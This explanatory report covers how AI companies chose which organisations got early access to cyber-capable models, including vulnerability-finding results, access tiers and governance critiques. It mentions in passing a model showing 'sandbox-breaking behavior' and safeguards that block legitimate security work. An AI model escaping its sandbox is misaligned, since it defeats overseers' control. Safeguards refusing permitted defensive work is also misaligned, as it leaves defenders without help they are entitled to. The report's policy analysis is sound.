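# Who decides which critical infrastructure is protected first from cyber-capable AI: private AI companies and the governance options

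## Why does early access to a cyber-capable AI model matter for critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals, telecoms and payments. These systems all depend on software, which contains mistakes. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the system's owner did not allow, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one. A patch is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability, but it protects a system only once somebody installs it.

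Until recently, few people could find serious vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a statement by the US AI company Anthropic, gives this as the reason many flaws went unnoticed for years. The statement also announced a cyber-capable model, meaning an AI model that can find vulnerabilities and build working attacks on them with little human help. Since April 2026, Anthropic and a few other companies have had such models and have let some organisations use them for defence before others, which is called early access. A company's scheme for granting early access to organisations it has vetted, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, is an access programme.

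Who gets early access affects people who will never use the models. Suppose the maker of a hospital's record system gets access in April and the maker of its infusion pumps does not. The hospital may then get fixes for the worst flaws in its record system months before it gets them for its pumps, without having had any say in who got access.

Infrastructure is also harder to repair than an office network, because much of it runs on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. An office laptop can restart overnight to install an update, but there may be no good time to stop a controller in a waterworks. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that testing and upgrading such systems can disrupt essential services, and that many operators are short of staff and money. Industrial systems can also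 react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt service.

### From discovery to an installed patch

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that many firewalls run on. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they gave the model the source code and a short request to look for a vulnerability, and repeated this about a thousand times. The search cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, although nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

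The next step after discovery is verification, since a reported flaw may be trivial or may not exist. Carlini and colleagues had another copy of the model weed out the unimportant reports, then paid security professionals to check the most severe ones by hand. The finder then discloses the flaw privately to the maintainer, the person or company that looks after the software. Anthropic commits to publishing the details within 135 days of that report. The maintainer writes and releases a patch, as OpenBSD's maintainers did. Finally, everyone who runs an OpenBSD firewall has to install the patch, which neither Anthropic nor the maintainers can do for them.

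An AI model can help a defender at most of these steps. It can search the code, remove duplicate reports, estimate how serious a flaw is and draft a patch. It helps least with installing the patch, which is the slow step in a power station or waterworks. Somebody has to test the change on the equipment and find a time to apply it.

An attacker has fewer tasks than a defender, and models speed up both of the main ones, finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it. Models also help attackers who haven't found a vulnerability themselves, because a published patch reveals where the flaw was, and every system without the patch still has it. Mythos Preview built working exploits from public information about known flaws with no human help, in one case in less than a day and for under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a skilled researcher usually needs days to weeks per flaw.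 A release that protects operators who install patches quickly therefore increases the danger to those who install them slowly.

### What Anthropic showed in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. The company said that in a few weeks of use, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Maintainers had by then fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could describe only a few.

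Besides the OpenBSD flaw, the best-known example was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play and convert video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. The flaw's age is good evidence that it was well hidden, but rather poor evidence that it was dangerous. Carlini and colleagues judged that it was not critical and that an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

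The most quoted figures concern the Firefox browser, where Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* explains that Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of 50 already known vulnerabilities, and it succeeded in 181 of the 250 trials (72.4%). The 181 exploits therefore involve at most 50 separate flaws, all of which Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed in the next version. The test setup also lacked the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines an attack to one part of the program, and other standard defences. The exploits were therefore no threat to anyone with an up-to-date browser, but they show that Mythos Preview could usually do a task that its predecessor almost never managed.

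In a broader test, the same team ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst failure each model could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

These results come from the company that makes the model, so outside tests carry some weight. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model that month, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models in simulated attacks with many steps. AISI later tested a newer version, which was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly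 tests of exploit-building, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

There is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview is better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. Some evidence supports this. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which gave them one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms. The security company Aisle reported that even some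 small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

The launch evidence also doesn't show how often the model raises false alarms overall. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the rate for the model's unfiltered output. Anthropic did report that its hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Help Net Security reported a worse result, with severity mismatches in 14 of 27 findings, and the rating was too high in 13 of those 14. A small utility that made repairs in the order the model ranked them could spend its limited time on the wrong ones.

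Epoch AI's reading seems the most reasonable. Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but it helped defenders more with sorting real flaws from false ones than with finding flaws, because a model that can build an exploit can prove that the flaw is real. If so, a defender without early access in April lost something of value, though less than the launch examples alone would suggest.

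### What the strongest models can do in late 2026

Mythos Preview is no longer the strongest model of its kind. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework, its first model to receive that rating. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system in expert-led tests, and built working exploits for them.

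AISI published a harder test on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI's earlier simulated networks contained a route planted for the attacker to find. For this test, it built a company network called Zero Energy with no planted route and put the design through a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. Zero Energy was also an enterprise network, so the results do not show that a model could take over industrial equipment such as a turbine.

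Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model in this line, in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Carlini and colleagues had pointed out in April that a model tested on published flaws may remember the answers from its training data. Evidence from Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, avoids this problem. He said Mozilla had been hardening Firefox with successive Claude models all year, leaving fewer and subtler flaws each time, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures.

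The public evidence is thinner for operational technology. Sabin describes a study by the security company Frenos, which gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The models did not carry out the plans, and Frenos did not name them, which makes the result hard to check.

Progress has also been faster than the people who measure it expected. AISI tracks how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that a model can complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months as of November 2025 and every 4.7 months as of February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

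### The defender's window

The case for early access depends on this pace. If one company has a capability today and many others will have it before long, there is an interval, the defender's window, when defenders can use it and most attackers cannot. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". Carlini and colleagues expect these models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but they worry that attackers could have the advantage during the transition if AI companies release models carelessly.

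The early-access window closes because competitors catch up, including the makers of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, and users can remove their safeguards. AISI has found that they trail the leading models by months. Every step from finding a flaw to installing its patch has to happen within that time. If a defender finds a flaw during the window but patches it after the window closes, the early discovery may not have hindered attackers.

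Whoever grants early access therefore influences the order in which systems become safe. An organisation with access can search its own code at once, but most of the influence probably comes through shared software. When the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, every hospital and bank that runs Linux can install the patch, including those outside Project Glasswing. Equipment doesn't benefit in this way if its software comes from a small supplier without access and shares little code with anything else. Anthropic's researchers also searched open-source projects of their own choosing. The essay on Schneier on Security objected that a private company was making "unilateral decisions" about which infrastructure to defend first.

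Early access to a cyber-capable model influences which infrastructure is protected first, but doesn't determine it. In April 2026, a utility without early access could still have done a good deal to protect itself. Carlini and colleagues had found high-severity and critical vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6, which any customer could buy. They thought a company new to such tools might find many hundreds. They also urged operators to install patches faster, turn on automatic updates where possible, and plan for old equipment that its maker no longer supports. An operator can also disconnect a pump controller from the internet without using AI.

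Access has since become less restricted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Pogorelec notes that Fable blocks penetration testing, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses, but that Anthropic's enterprise customers can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through a separate product without being approved for Mythos access. However, a water utility that buys its control software may have no source code to scan, so it depends on whether the supplier has checked the code for vulnerabilities.

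## How have AI companies chosen who gets access first?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had no application form for hospitals or water utilities that wanted access. It had already chosen its partners, and said many of them had been using the model for several weeks. OpenAI instead took applications, and asked for stronger proof of identity for more powerful tools. Both companies now take applications, sort applicants into tiers and keep the fullest access for a small group. Neither has published how it would choose between two deserving applicants.

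### Project Glasswing's first members

Anthropic named eleven outside partners at the launch of Project Glasswing. Nine are technology or security companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. None of the eleven is a hospital, a power company or a water utility. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later said the whole first group included roughly 50 organisations.

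Anthropic said it chose the partners because their systems make up a very large part of the world's "shared cyberattack surface", meaning the software that attackers can try to break into. A fix in shared software can reach everyone who runs it, and software makers can change the code, which most operators can't. If Anthropic could work closely with only about 50 organisations, makers of widely shared software were probably the right ones to begin with, although choosing them did little for specialised equipment.

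Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the eleven partners, also offered Mythos Preview to the other participants through their cloud services. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because almost any list of the world's most important software makers would include all three. But Anthropic published no ranking that outsiders could use to check whether it favoured them.

Cost was unlikely to stop the first members from using the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the preview period. The search that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost under $20,000, so the credits would pay for about 5,000 such searches. After the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to the security projects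 Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for the model through a separate program, Claude for Open Source.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations without access spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic for it. Lobbying works best for organisations that already know whom to contact, and a rural water utility is unlikely to know.

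### The June expansion and the 100-million-people estimate

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project. The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which Anthropic acknowledged had not been well represented in the first group. Many of the new members were again vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code many other organisations depend on. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. The new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model, so some may have started well after the announcement.

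In the same statement, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and said those companies might release them without safeguards. By that estimate, the head start that began in April would last 8 to 14 months. Most of the power and water organisations in the programme joined nearly two months after it began.

Anthropic said that a successful attack on the code of any partner in the new group could be catastrophic, and that for most partners "a major attack could affect more than 100 million people". This is the only number in the company's account of whom it chose.

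One problem is that the word "affect" covers both minor and serious harm. A company that leaks the email addresses of 120 million customers has affected more than 100 million people, while one whose faulty software shuts down hospitals serving three million has not, even though the shutdown could kill people and the leak would mostly be a nuisance. The estimate measures how many people an attack could reach, but it doesn't measure how badly the attack would hurt them or how quickly they could switch to a backup. It also leaves out how much the organisation needs help, so a bank with hundreds of security engineers and a charity with none would count the same if equally many people relied on their software.

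The test also favours suppliers over operators. Even a severe attack on a water utility with two million customers would not affect close to 100 million people, but an attack on the company that makes its pump controllers might. Anthropic did admit organisations from the water sector, which may have been suppliers or may have been among the minority of partners below the 100 million figure. Anthropic gave no other test for that minority.

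It isn't clear that Anthropic used the figure to choose anyone. The statement describes it as something most of the chosen partners have in common, not as a threshold applicants had to pass. Anthropic made the estimates itself and has not published its method. The figure is best read as a rough description of the group, and a utility could not use it to work out whether it would qualify.

### What Anthropic has not published

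Anthropic has never published the full list of Glasswing members. It also has not said which organisations it turned down, how it scored the candidates, or whether a rejected organisation could appeal.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Thieves could use a full list to choose which accounts to steal to get access to the model, and a rejected hospital might not want its application made public. But neither reason applies to the criteria, or to how many organisations in each sector applied and how many were accepted. Without those counts, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether few water utilities were members because Anthropic refused them or because few applied.

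Because the list is missing, operators also can't look up whether their suppliers are members. A hospital that buys its infusion pumps from a small manufacturer, for example, doesn't know whether anybody has used a model like Mythos Preview to search the pumps' software for vulnerabilities unless the manufacturer tells it.

Anthropic described the arrangement as a beginning. In April it suggested that an independent body that brings together companies and public organisations might eventually be the best place for such work. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme then had about 200 members, at most about one in a thousand of that number.

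### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its own access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that individuals went through an automated identity check, while organisations could request more permissive models through a limited partnership. A week after Project Glasswing launched, OpenAI added more tiers. The highest gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained further for defensive security work.

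GPT-5.4-Cyber refused fewer legitimate security requests than the ordinary model. It could also help with reverse engineering, working out what a finished program does without its source code. That could be useful to a water utility that has no source code to scan.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's release with Anthropic's more restrictive rollout. OpenAI later stated its principle: "Frontier defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in the hands of a few." The companies seem to have disagreed about how widely to share, but they were also sharing different things. OpenAI was loosening the limits on a model it already sold, while Anthropic was holding back a new one that it considered too dangerous for general release. OpenAI became more restrictive as its models improved.

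OpenAI soon followed GPT-5.4-Cyber with newer models. By June, it offered ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as penetration testing. On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of Daybreak, the company's set of security products. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

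OpenAI compared the tiers on a set of requests for advanced, mostly offensive help, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, so Blue access made little difference for this kind of work.

Many defenders don't need that kind of help, though. In another OpenAI test, models had to find vulnerabilities in a codebase, prove they were real and write a good report. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI attributed to shorter and less detailed reports. In August, a software maker that wanted to find and fix its own flaws may therefore have lost little by having only Blue, but a team that needed to prove an attack would work against a live system lost much more.

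That gap has since widened. Under OpenAI's terms at the end of November, an organisation needs Red approval to loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke through AISI's simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Blue approval alone is not enough, and individuals can't apply for Red. The newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval on top of Red. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported at the model's launch on 5 November that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first. The lowest tier of OpenAI's programme is now open, while the highest is nearly as selective as Project Glasswing was in April.

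OpenAI has published more about how it checks applicants than about how it chooses between them. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a business fills in a form, and an outside company, Persona, verifies its identity. OpenAI then decides internally whether the business is suitable, and for which tier. OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It also says that buying from OpenAI does not guarantee access.

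The last of those factors comes closest to a rule about priority. Read literally, it favours a security company or the maintainer of a popular program over a hospital that only wants to protect itself, much as Anthropic's estimate favours suppliers. OpenAI has not said how heavily it weighs this factor.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has also moved towards taking applications for access. Its Cyber Verification Program began as a way for security professionals to get past the safeguards on its ordinary models. In July 2026 it covered Opus and Sonnet but not Mythos. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was expanding the programme and working with security partners to offer the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 to more defenders.

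On 6 October, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers, all of which now include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software, responding to attacks and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers penetration testing and building exploits. It is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission, and up to 75 people in each can use it. Anthropic aims to answer within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.
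- **Specialized Access** covers the riskiest tests of critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Up to 25 people in each organisation can use it. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no target for an answer.

This is much better for a small utility than the arrangement in April, because the utility can apply without knowing anybody at Anthropic and may have an answer by the end of the week. Anthropic says Defense Access suits most critical infrastructure operators, and that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an operator for Specialized Access.

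The higher tiers require things that small operators often lack. An organisation that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must name its testing team and team leader and show evidence of their skill, such as professional certificates or published research. It must also prove that it has a security programme, which an infrastructure operator can do by citing its sector's security rules. A utility without a testing team must hire a firm that has its own approval for the tier and a second approval to work for customers. These precautions are sensible for a tool that builds working attacks, but they also mean that organisations with good security staff can get more out of the programme than organisations without any.

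The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* terms gives general reasons for turning applicants down: their work is not mainly defensive, Anthropic cannot confirm their identity, or there is a risk that somebody could divert the model or that a government could compel access to it. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. All of these reasons concern whether an applicant is safe to admit, rather than how urgently it needs protection or how many people would suffer if it failed.

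Project Glasswing has largely become part of this programme. Its members move into Specialized Access, the top tier, and need no new approval for current models. A newcomer to that tier has to show that it has permission to test such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic's private choices in April and June therefore still affect access, because a company that didn't get into Glasswing must now apply for a place that a similar company already has.

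### How the programmes compare

The table compares Glasswing as it ran until October with the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI had in force around the start of December.

| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak Trusted Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No general application; Anthropic chose the partners | Individuals for Defense Access; organisations for every tier | Individuals for Blue; businesses for Blue and Red; governments through a separate form |
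| What the company checks | Its own security requirements and the possible scale of an attack | Identity, type of work and account security; proof of testing skill for Red Team Access | Identity, intended use, risk and benefit to wider security |
| What approval unlocks | Mythos Preview | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with fewer blocks at each higher tier | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer refusals on the newest ones, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
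| How the company monitors use | Not described in the announcements | Keeps records of use; people review automated warnings | Monitors use and restricts it to approved internal work |
| Who pays | Anthropic, up to $100 million; then the partner | The user | The user, apart from subsidised places |
| Who can revoke access | Anthropic, with no published procedure | Anthropic, at its own discretion if it sees a breach of its policies | OpenAI; a contract does not guarantee access |

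The subsidised places come from OpenAI's promise of $1 billion in reduced-price access over six months for groups including local governments and infrastructure operators.

Monitoring is harder for infrastructure than it appears from the table. Anthropic keeps records so that it can spot customers who misuse the model. But when a power company searches its own software, those records may describe exactly how to attack that software, and some operators will hesitate to leave them with an outside company. Anthropic exempts some organisations from this record-keeping and plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage that they control. OpenAI also allows use without data retention, but organisations have to request it separately.

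An applicant that disagrees with a decision has few options under either programme. Anthropic lets it reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but Anthropic makes that decision too. Neither company's published terms offer an outside review.

Approved users can lose access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI made an error that disrupted some users' access to Daybreak Blue, then asked them to verify themselves again. It apologised, but said it would judge them under its current requirements and that reapplying did not guarantee renewed access. Such a disruption is more serious for a hospital halfway through checking a list of vulnerabilities than for a researcher between projects. The US government can also intervene, as it did in 2026 when it issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.

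### The November 2026 release pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to go slowly enough to build AI safely. The essay describes two delays that are easy to confuse.

The first concerns the training of a model that doesn't exist yet. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January and may extend the delay.

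In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are programs that check what people ask a model and what it answers, and block dangerous uses. Amodei gave no end date. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls.

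Organisations that already have access keep it during the pause. Rojas notes that Mythos 5.2 and Anthropic's other current models remain available, so a utility with Defense Access can keep using them.

The effect on the next model depends on whether vetted organisations can use it while the public waits, which Amodei's passage on the release pause leaves open. The October terms of the Cyber Verification Program say that its tiers include "new models moving forward", so Anthropic already has a way to give them access. If it does, a vetted group will again have a stronger model than everyone else, as in April, for as long as the classifiers fall short. The situation will be milder this time because the group will be larger than the original 50 and organisations will be able to apply to join it. But a place in the group will again matter more than it did while Anthropic was releasing its models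 to everyone.

If Anthropic instead keeps a new model from everyone outside the company, no infrastructure operator will get a head start from it. Anthropic would not have to choose between operators, and attackers who might have fooled the classifiers would not get the model. But defenders would lose some of the time they have before other developers reach the same level.

How many organisations can defend themselves with the strongest models now depends partly on the quality of the classifiers. Anthropic wrote in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release models like Mythos Preview to everyone. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards so cautious that they could block some legitimate security work, Axios reported. A classifier that could reliably tell a water utility's engineer from an attacker would make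 much of the vetting unnecessary, but until one exists, Anthropic and OpenAI will have to keep choosing whom to trust.

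## Should private companies make these choices?

Lie and Schneier (2026), in *The Mythos Question*, objected to Project Glasswing a week after its launch, although they did not accuse Anthropic of acting badly. David Lie is a computer-security researcher at the University of Toronto. The essay first ran in Canada's *Globe and Mail* on 14 April 2026 and also appears on Schneier on Security under another title. Its authors thought that holding the model back showed Anthropic was serious, and that giving it first to the largest software makers was sensible. They objected to Anthropic making the decision alone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

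1. A company that grants early access decides which critical infrastructure gets defended first and which has to wait, so it allocates public safety.
2. The company has limited staff, money and expertise, so it will miss things.
3. When it misses something in the software of a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say in the decision bear the cost.
4. Therefore the company's own judgment, however well intentioned, should not be the only authority.

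Lie and Schneier's conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that people who bear a serious risk should have some say in the decision that exposes them to it, or some way to challenge it. Most people accept this for governments but apply it less strictly to companies. Nobody votes on which flaws Microsoft fixes in its monthly security update, for example, though many hospitals run Windows. But the premise is reasonable here because Anthropic was choosing among other companies' products and across whole sectors, whereas Microsoft is deciding about its own products.

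The second premise shows that more people should take part in the decision, but not that they should be officials, because a public agency also has limited staff and expertise. Lie and Schneier worried most about specialised systems, such as medical devices, that outside experts understand better than Anthropic's engineers do.

Near the end of the essay, Lie and Schneier go further and say that a democratic society should not allow a for-profit corporation to make such a choice. But their premises only support giving other people a share in the decision. The company could still have a large part in it, because it knows the most about the model.

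### Why Anthropic decided by itself in April

There is a good case for what Anthropic did. In early 2026, only Anthropic and the people it had told knew in any detail what Mythos Preview could do. A public process could not have started until Anthropic described the model to someone, and an open hearing on which systems were weakest would also have informed attackers.

Waiting would also have delayed defenders. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London found that the launch partners' vulnerability disclosures nearly doubled in March, when they were already using the model but the public had not yet heard of Glasswing. Mosk compared the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to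 the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Anthropic's estimates implied a head start of 8 to 14 months, so a committee that took three months to write rules would have used up a good part of it.

In Mosk's figures, the share of the partners' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited did not change. Much of the fall therefore reflects the larger number of disclosures. The study is good evidence that the chosen firms used the model well, but it can't show whether a different group, with more hospital suppliers, would have prevented more harm.

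It is also doubtful that any public body was ready to choose. In *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue that the US government had cut resources at CISA, its agency for protecting critical infrastructure, and that AI companies filled the gap. Ji and Lohn want the government to lead this work, so they have no obvious reason to excuse the companies.

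Finally, people usually expect a company to keep a dangerous product off the market. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to write convincing fake text (Fortune, 2026). The large-scale harms it feared did not follow the model's release, so companies can be wrong about such dangers. But withholding a model is different from choosing who may use it. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from everyone, no defender would have had a head start, and once it wanted some defenders to have one, somebody had to choose them.

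Together, these reasons seem sufficient to justify a private decision in April. But they are mostly reasons for acting quickly, and they get weaker with time. Anthropic expanded the programme in June after several weeks of work with the US government, among others, so by then it could have asked a public body to set or approve its criteria. The need to act quickly in April doesn't explain why the criteria were still set privately months later.

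### No public mandate

Critics of Glasswing often treat four separate complaints as one: that the companies have no public mandate, that they have conflicts of interest, that nobody holds them accountable for what they leave out, and that everyone comes to depend on a few of them. The evidence and remedies differ for each complaint.

One complaint is that nobody authorised Anthropic to decide whose safety comes first, which was true in April. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the people who study AI's wider effects on society were also "not at the table". How much they would have added depends on the decision. A patients' group, for example, may have a good deal to say about whether hospitals should come before payment systems, because that depends on which harms matter most, but probably has little to say about whether browser makers should come before the makers of operating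 systems.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to accept part of the complaint. Bolt (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* that he is uneasy about private firms controlling AI and would prefer joint governance to control by the government alone.

In October, Anthropic was promoting a bill in Congress that would give the government some power over new models. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, the technology writer Brian Merchant objected to AI companies writing their own rules. According to the Politico report that Merchant quotes, officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill as Politico describes it would let officials block a model but not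 decide who gets it first, so it would mostly not address this complaint.

Anthropic can reply that it consulted the US government. That gives its choices some public backing in the United States, but much less in the other countries whose hospitals and power grids run the same software. A simple rule such as "trustworthy defenders first" would still involve a political choice, because somebody has to decide who is trustworthy. An American company might pick the firm whose software most of its customers use, while somebody in Portugal might pick the Portuguese government's cybersecurity agency.

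### Conflicts of interest

At least five of the eleven outside launch partners had become investors in Anthropic by the time its shares began trading in November. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports from Anthropic's final prospectus that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% at that point. Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom joined Google in a $26 billion private purchase of shares at the offer price.

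Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, but both companies have other ways to influence Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121 billion with Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses what it pays for. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's prospectus describes these three companies as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and warns that Anthropic may not be able to foresee or manage every resulting conflict. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told Axios that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

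ITPro noted that partners Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple had also supported Anthropic's legal action against the US Department of Defense, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

None of this shows that Anthropic chose a partner for its money or its support, and the big cloud companies were obvious choices. Favouritism is more likely to matter in close cases. Madhavi Singh, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, points out that CrowdStrike got access while its smaller rivals did not. Singh also asks how Anthropic decided what counted as critical, since Meta and Oracle were missing from the list. To check for favouritism, someone would have to compare CrowdStrike with the nearest rival that Anthropic considered and turned down, but Anthropic has not said whether it turned any down.

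Singh thinks Glasswing may also break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. One risk is that competitors who share technical information also begin to coordinate their business, which seems a fair worry because the group includes several direct competitors. The other is that the members are jointly refusing to deal with outsiders. This charge looks weaker because the public record shows that Anthropic chose the partners and contains no evidence that the partners agreed to keep others out.

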